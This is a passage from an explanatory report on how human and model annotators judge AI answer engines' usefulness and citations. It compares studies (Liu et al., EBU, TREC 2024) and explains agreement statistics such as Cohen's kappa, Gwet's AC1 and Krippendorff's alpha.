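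The correlation between usefulness and precision is based on only four systems. Its usual 95% interval runs from about −0.999 to +0.07, so the data are compatible with anything from a near-perfect inverse relationship to none. If usefulness and precision were unrelated, the two rankings of the four systems would still be at least this close to exactly reversed one time in six.

The direction of the relationship also depends on how one groups the answers.

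| Group | Usefulness (out of 5) | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| **By system** | | |
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% |
| **By type of question** | | |
| Google searches with a short answer in Wikipedia | 4.62 | 77.4% |
| Google searches with only a long answer there | 4.55 | 74.8% |
| Google searches with neither | 4.52 | 73.5% |
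| All other questions | 4.43 | 72.3% |

The four rows for systems give −0.96, but the four rows for types of question give +0.96. The second figure is no more reliable than the first. The two are compatible because easy questions may lead to both better answers and better citations, while some systems may gain precision in ways that make their answers worse.

Liu and colleagues suggest that copying from sources can produce answers with accurate citations but low ratings. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it had found. The citations were accurate, but the answer was largely irrelevant. Bing Chat's text was by far the closest to its sources, which is consistent with its low rating. Copying doesn't explain the order of the other systems, because YouChat copied more closely than Perplexity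 but was rated higher.

These averages can't show whether answers with better citations get lower ratings within a given system and type of question. Liu and colleagues released their annotations of thousands of individual answers, so other researchers could check. Whatever the correlation, a usefulness rating can't replace a citation check, because YouChat had the highest usefulness rating and the worst citations of the four systems.

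### What expertise adds

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues chose participants who could ask questions in their own field, many of them experienced doctoral students or researchers. All 21 participants found citations that did not support the text. One noticed that a statement was true but didn't seem to be in the source, which would be hard to tell without knowing the subject. All 21 also wanted more detail, and 14 found the answers simplistic.

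These reactions are much less favorable than the crowd workers' rating of 4.50 out of 5, even though the participants used later versions of three of the same products. Expertise probably explains part of the difference. The method also contributes, since people who spend 90 minutes thinking aloud to researchers will find more faults than people who tick a box. The interviews are a good way to find out what goes wrong, but they don't measure how often it happens.

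Huebscher and colleagues collected pairwise choices from two groups. The Experts were 40 active academics, mostly doctoral students and postdocs in relevant fields. The Advocates were 17 people who run public workshops on climate change. The study treats them as motivated non-specialists, but they were hardly laypeople, since nine had PhDs.

The Experts also compared answers from four models with answers that people wrote with help from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the resulting Elo scores.

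| Answers from | Overall | Knowledge | Presentation | Citations | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1115 | 1067 | 1098 | 1244 | 862 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1015 | 970 | 1062 | 1043 | 1042 |
| People with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1015 | 831 | 922 | 842 | 1486 |
| OpenAI o3 | 950 | 1078 | 935 | 808 | 716 |
| GPT-5 | 906 | 975 | 902 | 970 | 633 |

The answers that people had helped to write ranked last for knowledge but tied for second overall, while o3 ranked first for knowledge but fourth overall. Images are a likely reason, although they were optional. Citations may also have lowered o3's overall ranking, since about a quarter of its links were made up. Experts' overall choices can evidently depend on features that have little to do with their expertise.

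The Experts' scores were also much closer together for knowledge than for citations or images. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the Experts did not have time to check every technical detail, whereas anyone can see whether an answer has a good chart. If so, hiring specialists has limited benefit unless the study also pays them for the time to check facts.

A third group, six senior academics whom the study calls the Scientists, repeated 72 of the comparisons on which the Experts and a model judge had disagreed. The Scientists ranked GPT-5 second, whereas the Experts had ranked it last. Huebscher and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, because the Experts had already edited and compared answers produced with Gemini in two earlier phases of the study, and GPT-5 writes more tersely and uses more mathematical notation. That is plausible, but the Scientists' scores have margins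 of more than 100 points either way, so their ranking is too uncertain to show which group was right.

The Advocates produced good answers. Experts rated the answers that Advocates had edited at 1048, and those of their fellow Experts at 1013. Huebscher and colleagues consider the Advocates weaker judges because they gave similar scores to different kinds of answer. The scores only partly support this. The Advocates rated three kinds of answer almost equally, at 1050 to 1066, but rated the Experts' answers much lower, at 984. Their scores covered a wider range than the Experts' scores did, though the width of the range doesn't show which group was right.

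Experts' comments can be more useful than their votes. On a question about a set of climate simulations, the answer with the most votes named the wrong version of the atmospheric model, according to the explanation Gemini 2.5 Pro gave when drafting the grading rubric. An annotator's written feedback had pointed out this kind of error. Votes alone would not have recorded that objection, so it makes sense to ask specialists for their reasons.

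### Journalists and their own outlets

Journalists were the annotators for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists evaluated 2,709 responses on five criteria:

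- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims
- the separation of opinion from fact
- editorialization, where the assistant adds a point of view that the cited source doesn't contain
- context, meaning whether a non-expert would get a complete picture that doesn't mislead

For each criterion, the journalists could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". The accompanying *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. Overall, 45% of responses had a significant issue on at least one criterion. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

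This method makes it harder for good writing to hide a serious fault, and unlike a single helpfulness rating, it shows where the faults are. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its responses, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three, and most of the difference came from sourcing.

The journalists' knowledge of their own outlets helped them evaluate the answers. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France programme as if it were news. The evaluator recognised the programme as satire, and the broadcaster's transcript showed that Gemini had changed the wording of the quote. A crowd worker who followed Gemini's link would have found an unrelated video from *The Telegraph*.

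But the journalists' employers also have a reason to welcome a high error rate. The EBU report's foreword demands that publishers get more control over how AI companies use their content, and asks regulators to consider the prominence of public broadcasters in AI assistants. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW's announcement of the study, includes a call for creators to receive "a fair share in the returns". None of this shows that any journalist rated unfairly.

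The conflict matters most where the guidelines leave room for judgement. Anyone can check that ChatGPT was wrong to name Francis as the current pope after his death, without having to trust a broadcaster. It is harder to judge ChatGPT's claim that a French politician lacked "experience" when the source suggested a lack of "preparation". The evaluator from the Spanish broadcaster RTVE called this a very relevant nuance, but an annotator with no connection to the source might have accepted the wording.

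The comparisons between assistants and between questions are more trustworthy than the headline figure of 45%. A general bias against AI companies would raise the error rates of all four assistants, so it can't easily explain why Gemini did so much worse on sourcing. It also wouldn't explain why, leaving sourcing aside, 48% of responses on whether Trump was starting a trade war had significant issues, compared with 9% of responses on how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

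The wording of the questions may also have affected that figure. Each began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would include. When Perplexity found nothing about the Musk salute on the Georgian broadcaster's site, it answered that, according to the site, he had not made one. That inference was wrong, but the instruction made it more likely.

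Journalists' inside knowledge makes them worth keeping as raters, and a study can measure the effect of their loyalties by having them also rate answers based on another outlet's reporting. Four of the broadcasters collected their answers in English, so their journalists could rate each other's answers without translation. If journalists consistently rated answers based on their own outlet more harshly than outsiders did, researchers could read the disputed answers to see whether the journalists had caught errors that outsiders missed or had objected to things that wouldn't mislead anyone.

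## Measuring agreement between annotators

To find out how much labels depend on who assigns them, researchers give some items to two or more annotators and compare the labels. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two annotators labelled the same way. With three or more annotators, researchers usually average it over all pairs of annotators.

Annotators sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two annotators don't read the sources and each label 90% of citations "supported" at random. They will both choose "supported" for 81% of citations and both choose "not supported" for 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time. Chance-corrected measures try to remove chance agreement from the score.

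### Five measures

Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1 share one formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative score means less than chance would produce. The three measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement, which nobody can observe directly. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that the estimate always depends on an assumption about how annotators would label if any agreement between them were due to chance.

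Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. For each label, the probability that both choose it by chance is the share of items to which one annotator gave it times the share to which the other did. Chance agreement is the sum of these probabilities. For the two annotators who don't read the sources, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. That equals their observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Each item's score is the share of annotator pairs who agree. If four of five annotators choose "supported" and one chooses "not supported", 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so the item scores 0.6. Observed agreement is the average of these scores over all items. To calculate chance agreement, researchers pool everyone's labels, square each label's share of the total and add the squares.

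Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is what researchers would get by pairing labels at random from the whole data set. They also choose how to measure the distance between two labels. Any mismatch between unordered labels counts as 1, but for ordered labels they can use the squared difference, so that a mismatch between "full support" and "no support" counts four times as much as one between "full support" and "partial support".

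Gwet's AC1 also pools the labels but calculates chance agreement differently. It multiplies each category's share of the labels by the combined share of the other categories, adds up the products, and divides the total by the number of categories minus one.

Unweighted kappa and AC1 ignore the order of labels, so a disagreement between full and partial support counts the same as one between full support and none. Weighted kappa and AC2, the weighted form of AC1, give partial credit when two labels are close. With three ordered labels and the usual linear weights, neighbouring labels get half credit and opposite labels get none.

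The table follows James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing between these measures.

| Measure | Number of annotators | Ordered labels | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two at a time | No | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Only in weighted form | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | No | No, every item needs the same number of labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes |
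| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Only as AC2 | Yes |

Alpha's flexibility makes it convenient for large projects, in which few annotators label everything.

### The same agreement with different scores

Suppose two annotators label 100 citations as good or bad and agree on 90. The set could be balanced, with about half the citations bad, or lopsided, with nearly all of them good.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
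|---|---|---|
| Both choose "supported" | 45 | 88 |
| Both choose "not supported" | 45 | 2 |
| Only annotator A chooses "supported" | 5 | 5 |
| Only annotator B chooses "supported" | 5 | 5 |
| **Percentage agreement** | 90% | 90% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| **Fleiss' kappa formula** | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| **Krippendorff's alpha** | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the balanced set, each annotator uses each label half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 for both kappa and AC1. Kappa and AC1 are therefore both (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

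In the lopsided set, each annotator labels 93 citations "supported" and 7 "not supported". Cohen's chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87, which leaves little room for the annotators to do better than chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. For AC1, chance agreement is 0.93 × 0.07 + 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.13, so the score is (0.90 − 0.13) ÷ (1 − 0.13), or 0.89.

Kappa is low because each annotator found seven bad citations, but only two were the same. If they had picked their seven at random, they would have had about 0.5 in common on average, and if they had agreed perfectly, they would have had all seven. Two is 23% of the way from 0.5 to 7. The 88 citations that both called "supported" hardly affect kappa, because two people who label nearly everything "supported" will agree on most of those by chance.

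AC1 is based on a different assumption about chance agreement, which *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls "occasional guessing". Annotators always label easy cases correctly and choose between two labels at random on hard ones, so they disagree on about half of the hard cases. If they disagree on 10 cases in 100, there are probably about 20 hard cases, including 10 on which they agreed by luck. That puts chance agreement at 10%, close to the 13% from Gwet's formula.

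The formula matches the model less closely for the balanced set. This set also has 10 disagreements, so the model again implies 10% chance agreement, but the formula gives 50%. The paper on Gwet's model calls the formula biased. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's chance agreement can never exceed 50%. It also shrinks as one label becomes dominant, which keeps AC1 close to percentage agreement in lopsided sets.

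### Lopsided labels in real studies

Statisticians call this the prevalence effect because the score depends on how common each label is. It appears in several recent studies of AI answers, since most of the answers were good.

*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced software for building and evaluating answer systems. Two annotators checked its output on an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. One task was to decide whether the retrieved passages supported each statement in a reference answer. For *Alice*, one annotator marked all 30 statements as supported and the other marked 29, so they agreed on 96.7%. AC1 was 0.966, but kappa was 0.

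When one annotator uses only one label and the other uses more than one, kappa is 0 however often they agree. It would still have been 0 if the other annotator had rejected 15 of the 30 statements. If neither annotator rejects anything, chance agreement is 100% and the formula for kappa divides by zero. This happened with the ratings of how well the answers addressed the questions on anatomy and social media, because both annotators gave every answer full marks.

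The same annotators had much higher kappas on a task with more varied labels. When they judged whether retrieved passages on *Alice* were useful, they agreed on 95.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.892. When they judged whether passages supported the statements in answers on social media, they agreed on 95.4% of statements, but kappa was only 0.615 because nearly all the statements were supported.

In *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025), an even smaller difference in labels had a larger effect. Park, Baek and colleagues built a set of ambiguous questions with AI-written answers and had annotators check 60 of them. The last two columns of the table are derived from the paper's agreement figures and do not appear in the paper itself.

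| Annotators were asked whether | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Items with a split vote | Items everyone rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the question is ambiguous in the stated way | 0.978 | 0.589 | 2 | 1 |
| the clarified questions resolve the ambiguity | 0.989 | 0.851 | 1 | 2 |
| the long answer matches the short answers | 0.989 | −0.006 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same agreement, with one split vote each, but kappa falls from 0.851 to −0.006 because the annotators unanimously rejected two items in one case and none in the other. When rejections are this rare, a couple of items out of 60 can change a study's reported agreement from excellent to none.

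These figures are more useful for showing how the arithmetic works than for judging the quality of the questions. They fit three annotators per item, but the paper describes five, and its main text gives kappas of 0.92, 0.89 and 0.95 for the same three checks.

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied a system that answers the public's questions from the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three annotators rated 100 answers from 1 to 5. For faithfulness, meaning whether the retrieved articles support the answer, the mean rating was 4.78 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01. Relevance and the quality of the retrieved articles had lower mean ratings (4.18 and 4.21) but higher alphas (0.50 and 0.60).

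### What a low score means

Hussain and Nielbo call the alpha of 0.01 an artefact of the high ratings, arguing that even perfectly consistent annotators would score near 0 if almost every answer received the same rating. But under the formula, if annotators never disagree, observed disagreement is 0 and alpha is 1, provided that at least one answer gets a different rating from the rest. An alpha of 0.01 means that the annotators disagreed 99% as much as they would have if someone had shuffled their ratings among the answers.

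Their ratings may still have contained some information. The average of the three annotators' ratings correlated at 0.59 with a model judge's ratings, which would be surprising if they had rated at random. One annotator may have been consistently stricter than the others, which would lower alpha without changing how the averages rank the answers.

Other researchers also attribute low kappa to lopsided labels. Park and colleagues write that their kappa is low because nearly everyone chose "yes" nearly every time, not because annotators genuinely disagreed. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 where one annotator used only the dominant label, and relies on percentage agreement and AC1 instead. Gwet's own handbook chapter, *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, presents AC1 as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa.

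Suppose two annotators each label 95% of citations correctly, whether the citation is good or bad, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of citations in any set, but their kappa will depend on what share of the citations are bad.

| Share of citations that are bad | Kappa | AC1 | Share of one annotator's "not supported" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
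| 10% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 3% | 0.33 | 0.89 | 37% |

Kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.33 although the annotators are equally careful throughout. The lower value comes from working on a good system, so it doesn't show that the annotators are unreliable. As answer engines improve, kappa is likely to fall even if the annotators stay the same.

But the last column supports the opposing view, that a low kappa is a warning about the data. When only 3% of citations are bad, an annotator's occasional mistakes on good citations outnumber the bad citations they find, so most of their "not supported" labels are wrong. Kappa falls as those labels become less trustworthy, while AC1 rises.

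The rare label is usually the one researchers care about, since they check citations largely to find the bad ones. In the lopsided set of 100, each annotator marked 7% of the citations as bad, but they agreed on only two bad citations and together flagged 12 different ones. Anyone who wanted to remove the bad citations, or study what went wrong with them, would not know which of the 12 were actually bad.

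AC1 can be high even when one judge flags none of the statements that the others flag. Rehman and colleagues also compared their annotators with a model judge, which labelled the same 175 statements from the answers on social media. On average, it agreed with the annotators 93.1% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.926 and a kappa of −0.010. These figures imply that one annotator flagged 15 statements as unsupported, the other flagged 7 of those 15, and the model flagged only one, which neither annotator had flagged.

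Rehman and colleagues describe the percentage agreement and AC1 as very strong, but add that the model and the annotators seldom picked out the same unsupported statements. The model estimated the average score fairly well, at 0.983 against the annotators' 0.952, but it failed as a way to catch unsupported statements in this document. Of the three measures, only kappa shows this failure. The model did somewhat better on the other two documents, with kappas of 0.257 and 0.303.

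AC1 mostly measures how often annotators give the same label, while kappa is closer to a measure of whether they can tell good items from bad in that particular set. AC1 is therefore not a corrected version of kappa, and *Multi-Label Agreement* cites Vach and Gerke's objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what a study measures. But it also cites simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa from sample to sample when some labels were much more common than others, which is an advantage in a small study.

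A kappa of 0 based on one rejected statement, as in the *Alice* case, doesn't show that the annotators lacked this ability, because there were too few bad statements to test it. Rehman and colleagues deliberately asked only questions that the documents could answer, so they could expect mostly supported statements.

Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring agreement on a separate set with more bad items. For example, they could attach the wrong source to some statements without telling the annotators. They should still estimate the error rate from ordinary answers, because the altered set would exaggerate it.

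### What percentage agreement leaves unknown

The 82% agreement on citation support that Liu and colleagues found comes from 250 randomly chosen answers with three annotators each. They also measured agreement between pairs of annotators on four other judgements:

| Judgement | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer is fluent | 88.5% |
| Whether the answer is useful | 86.4% |
| Whether a statement needs a citation | 94.6% |
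| Whether a citation supports its statement | 82.0% |
| Whether a statement's citations together fully support it | 82.2% |

For fluency and usefulness, they first merged the five points of the scale into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". This raises the agreement percentages, because two annotators who chose 4 and 5 counted as agreeing.

Liu and colleagues describe these rates as high, but they did not correct them for chance. The correction depends on how often annotators used each label. If there were two labels and annotators used them equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, and the 82.0% agreement on citations would give a kappa of 0.64. If they chose "supports" for 90% of citations, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be 0. The true value is probably closer to the first, because 74.5% of citations in the whole study supported their statements, and two labels split in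 that proportion would give a kappa of about 0.53. But annotators chose between full, partial and no support, so calculating kappa exactly would require the counts for each label.

The highest agreement percentage, 94.6%, may be the least informative. Liu and colleagues write that almost all statements needed a citation. If annotators marked 97% of statements that way, they would agree on 94.2% by chance, and kappa would be only 0.07. If the calculation included statements that already had a citation, the annotators agreed on those automatically, because the interface kept them all.

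The usefulness ratings have a similar problem, since they averaged 4.50 out of 5 across the whole study. If 90% of the merged ratings were "agree" and the rest were split evenly between the other two options, chance agreement would be 81.5% and kappa would be about 0.26.

Liu and colleagues also report F1 scores of 91.0% or more between individual annotators and the majority label. These scores largely repeat the pairwise figures. When three annotators split two to one, two of the three match the majority, but only one of the three pairs agrees. As a result, agreement with the majority is always halfway between pairwise agreement and 100%. For citations, where pairwise agreement is 82%, that gives 91%.

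None of this shows that the annotators did poor work. A kappa of 0.5 or more on citation support would be respectable for a judgement with so many borderline cases. But since most answers had only one annotator, the 82% agreement rate describes the labels used for the results. At that rate, all three annotators agreed on about 73% of citations.

### How much agreement is enough

Many studies interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

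- 0 or below: poor
- up to 0.20: slight
- 0.21 to 0.40: fair
- 0.41 to 0.60: moderate
- 0.61 to 0.80: substantial
- 0.81 to 1.00: almost perfect

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries in their scale were arbitrary but recommended it as a useful guideline. Simplified versions are still common. For example, the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives thresholds of 0.6 for acceptable agreement and 0.8 for strong agreement.

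These thresholds ignore how common each label is. In the table of annotators who were always 95% accurate, agreement would drop from "almost perfect" to "fair" as bad citations became rarer. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the thresholds are also unsuitable for AC1. On the lopsided set of 100 citations, agreement would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, so a researcher could choose the coefficient that gives the more favorable rating.

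A more useful threshold depends on what the labels are for. If a study uses one annotator's labels to decide which individual answers are safe to publish, it needs high agreement on the bad ones. If it averages labels over hundreds of answers to compare two systems, it can tolerate more disagreement, as long as the annotators don't favour one system. Combining several annotators' labels for each item also helps. James notes that measures designed for single annotators often underestimate how stable the combined labels are.

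High agreement also doesn't make labels correct. Annotators told to mark a citation "supported" whenever the page mentions the same topic might agree almost perfectly while accepting many bad citations. James therefore recommends reporting agreement alongside evidence of validity, such as comparisons with an external reference.

### What a study should report

A full table of labels is the most important item, because readers can calculate the other measures from it. For two annotators and two labels, it needs only four numbers. A study should report:

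- the number of items and annotators, how many labels each item received, and how the researchers chose the items
- the counts for every combination of labels, recorded before annotators discussed their disagreements
- percentage agreement and at least one chance-corrected measure, with its exact name and any weights or distances
- agreement on each label separately, especially the rare one
- a confidence interval for each coefficient
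- whether the final labels come from one annotator, a majority vote or a discussion

One way to measure agreement on the rare label is to divide the number of times the annotators' uses of it matched by the total number of times they used it. In the lopsided set, they used "not supported" 14 times, and 4 of those labels matched, so agreement was 29% on bad citations, compared with 95% on good ones. These two percentages are easier to interpret than kappa or AC1.

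Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that a variance formula built into SPSS and other software is invalid for confidence intervals around Fleiss' kappa.

*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), a study from outside AI evaluation, reports nearly the full list. Three annotators decided whether newspaper articles expressed uncertainty about economic policy. The paper gives percentage agreement, kappa with intervals, AC1, the share of positive articles and complete label tables, all based on labels from before the annotators settled their differences. Over 120 comparisons, agreement was 87.5% and kappa was 0.74. Two of the three pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.83 and 0.90, but the third had 0.47, a difference that the average obscures. The third pair had only 40 articles in common, and the interval for its kappa runs from 0.16 to 0.73, or from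 "slight" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

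## Why annotators disagree, and what can be done

A low kappa shows that annotators chose different labels, but not why. One may have missed a sentence in the source, they may have read the guidelines differently, or the item may allow more than one reasonable label. The cause matters because a second look will correct an oversight but won't settle what a vague guideline means. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a study of search results, points out that nobody knows how much disagreement comes from inattention and how much from different ideas of what counts as relevant.

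### Where disagreement comes from

Careless reading is the simplest cause. In the TREC 2024 support evaluation, one answer stated that Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage gives both ages and calls the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", yet the annotator chose "no support". Thakur and colleagues count this as a mistake, and the label is hard to defend.

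Annotators also contradict themselves. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, searched TREC collections for pairs of nearly identical documents that annotators had judged separately. After excluding pairs in which both copies were labelled "not relevant", they found that the two copies had different labels in 15% to 24% of pairs, depending on the collection. Annotators seem to be less consistent when more time passes between judgements. In one web collection, an average of 457 other documents lay between the two copies of an inconsistent pair, compared with 207 for a consistent pair, so annotators had probably forgotten their criteria or gradually changed them.

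Even careful annotators disagree when guidelines are unclear. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), eight academics relabeled search results from a 2019 TREC evaluation. Both annotators of the query "is cdg airport in main paris" wanted a perfect passage to give the distance or travel time to the city, but they differed on what made a passage partially relevant. One accepted passages about the cost of the journey, while the other wanted at least the airport's position relative to Paris. Their agreement on the query was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.08. One more line in the guidelines could have settled the matter.

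Annotators with different knowledge can interpret the same question differently. "Dog day afternoon meaning" could be about the phrase or the film, but someone who has never heard of the film will think only of the phrase. Annotators from outside the United States generally found American topics harder. Differences in expertise have a similar effect. In *Relevance assessment*, Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues compared people who wrote the questions, other experts in the same task, and non-experts, and found low agreement.

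Some questions have no single right label. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one of Parry and colleagues' annotators imagined someone asking how the condition would affect a brother or sister. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the definitions and needed only the specific types, and so rejected nearly everything. Their agreement was close to chance (kappa 0.06). Both readings are sensible, so more careful annotation would not have resolved the disagreement.

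Annotators may still disagree even when organisers choose one reading of a query and describe who is asking. Parry and colleagues gave annotators a shared description for each of three queries, yet agreement was 79% higher on the medium-difficulty query than on the hardest one. They conclude that the query's ambiguity matters most, though three queries are too few to be sure.

Disagreements over partial support mostly come from unclear guidelines or from statements with no single right label. One TREC answer stated that Swift's relationship at 20 with Taylor Lautner, who was 17, "was controversial due to the age difference". The cited passage gives their ages and remarks that the relationship was possibly illegal in many states. The annotator chose full support and GPT-4o chose partial support. Thakur and colleagues side with the annotator, but a strict reader could object that one writer's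 disapproval doesn't show that the relationship was controversial. A rule about how much annotators may infer from a passage would settle many such cases, although some sentences will always be borderline.

Even a single annotator can apply the middle label inconsistently. Scholer and colleagues found pairs of duplicate documents whose two copies had been given different relevance labels. In the two web collections with three grades of relevance, 82% and 72% of these pairs had one copy labelled "not relevant" and the other "partially relevant".

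### People and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

The TREC 2024 support study is unusually useful here because it was large, with 10,907 human labels covering 45 runs on 36 topics, and because Thakur and colleagues re-examined the disputed labels. On 22 topics, NIST's annotators read each sentence and its cited passage and chose a label from scratch. On the other 14, they also saw GPT-4o's label and could keep or change it. GPT-4o labelled everything on its own, one passage at a time.

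People and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of the pairs that people judged from scratch, and for 72% of the pairs where people saw the model's label first. Readers can also work out what kinds of disagreement remained from the paper's label counts.

| | From scratch | Model's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| One chose partial, the other full or none | 36.6% | 20.4% |
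| One chose full, the other none | 7.4% | 7.5% |

When annotators labeled from scratch, 83% of the disagreements involved partial support. Some of that is inevitable because partial support lies between the other two labels, but if the labels were independent and in the same proportions, only 65% of disagreements would involve it. Correcting the 56% agreement for chance gives a kappa of about 0.33.

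When GPT-4o and people disagreed, GPT-4o usually chose the higher level of support. It did so for 31% of the pairs, and people did so for 13%. People also used "no support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o did. The wording of the labels doesn't explain this and, if anything, should have made people use "no support" less. The published definition reserves that label for passages that are "completely irrelevant", while GPT-4o's prompt asked only whether the passage supported any part of the statement.

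### Labels that people see first

When annotators see a label suggested by a model, they tend to start from it and look for a reason to change it instead of deciding for themselves. Psychologists call this anchoring. It makes agreement hard to interpret, because an annotator who accepts the model's label without much thought counts as agreeing with it.

The results in the table are consistent with annotators anchoring on the suggestions in borderline cases. Nearly all the extra agreement came from pairs in which one judge would have chosen partial support, where a hesitant annotator has the least reason to overrule a suggestion. The share of conflicts between full and no support hardly changed, but it should have fallen if the suggestions had mostly helped people notice evidence they would otherwise have missed.

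But the two conditions used different topics, so part of the rise from 56% to 72% may have come from easier material. GPT-4o's labels give a partial check, since it worked the same way in both conditions. It labeled 36% of the pairs "partial" in the first set of topics and 32% in the second. If people had agreed with each label as often as they did when labeling from scratch, this shift in GPT-4o's labels would have raised agreement by only about one percentage point. The second set could still have been easier in other ways, or its annotators could have been more lenient.

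Anchoring had less effect on the average score, at least here. With half credit for partial support, people's average citation score was 11 points below GPT-4o's when they judged from scratch and 9 points below when they could see its labels.

Scholer and colleagues found a related effect in annotation done without a model. In one web collection, annotators who saw a second copy of a document changed their label to "relevant" about 3% of the time, but 8% of the time when they had just labelled another document relevant. The influence came from the annotator's own previous label, so this is only indirect evidence of how a model's suggestions affect annotators.

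A direct test would split each topic's pairs at random between the two conditions and include some deliberately wrong suggestions. The share of wrong suggestions that annotators kept would measure anchoring. Organisers who want the model's help without its influence can reveal its label only after the annotator has chosen one, then allow a correction. This loses much of the time saved, but it gives them an independent label to compare with the final one.

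### Who was right about the disputed labels?

Thakur and colleagues took about 15 disputed pairs from each topic, 537 in all, and had a new annotator judge them carefully from scratch. The new annotator agreed with GPT-4o more often than with NIST's annotators. The last column can be derived from the other two.

| Original condition | Matched NIST's annotator | Matched GPT-4o | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
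| From scratch | 31% (kappa −0.03) | 51% (kappa 0.29) | 18% |
| Model's label shown | 37% (kappa 0.07) | 52% (kappa 0.27) | 11% |

Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that model judges can be a reliable alternative for support assessment. The way the researchers chose the pairs helped push the kappas for the NIST annotators very low. GPT-4o and the NIST annotator had already disagreed on every pair, so the fresh annotator could match at most one of them. If the two were equally good, even a flawless third person would match each of them no more than half the time. A kappa of −0.03 on these pairs therefore doesn't mean that two people would agree only by chance on ordinary pairs.

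The gap between 31% and 51% is more informative. On undisputed pairs, the fresh annotator would have matched both judges or neither, so only disputed pairs can put one judge ahead. Disputed pairs made up 44% of the from-scratch labels, so over all the from-scratch pairs, the annotator would have agreed with GPT-4o about 9 points more often than with NIST's annotators (44% of the 20-point gap). Where annotators had seen the model's label, the difference would be about 4 points.

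Those estimates depend on one person's standards. The fresh annotator chose full support for half of the disputed pairs, while GPT-4o chose partial support for about half and NIST's annotators chose no support for 47%. The fresh annotator was therefore the most lenient of the three, and that alone would produce more matches with GPT-4o, the more lenient of the two original judges. A stricter person might have agreed more often with NIST's annotators. A few more fresh annotators would have shown how much the estimates depended on leniency.

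The fresh annotator may also have had more time per pair than people working through thousands of them. If so, the study partly compares careful reading with routine reading, not just people with a model. Cases such as the Joe Jonas sentence show that some of NIST's "no support" labels were clearly wrong. But the fresh annotator also rejected GPT-4o's label on almost half of the disputed pairs, so the model is a poor substitute for a careful second reading of difficult cases.

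Llama 3.1, another language model, agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.46. But it was given the same prompt, and the two models may share faults.

### Why rankings can survive disagreement

Researchers in information retrieval have long known that annotators disagree, but most continued to use the labels. Their main justification comes from *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000), which used search results from TREC-4. The person who wrote each question had already judged the documents, and two more annotators then judged a sample of them for each question. According to NIST, 14 people took part.

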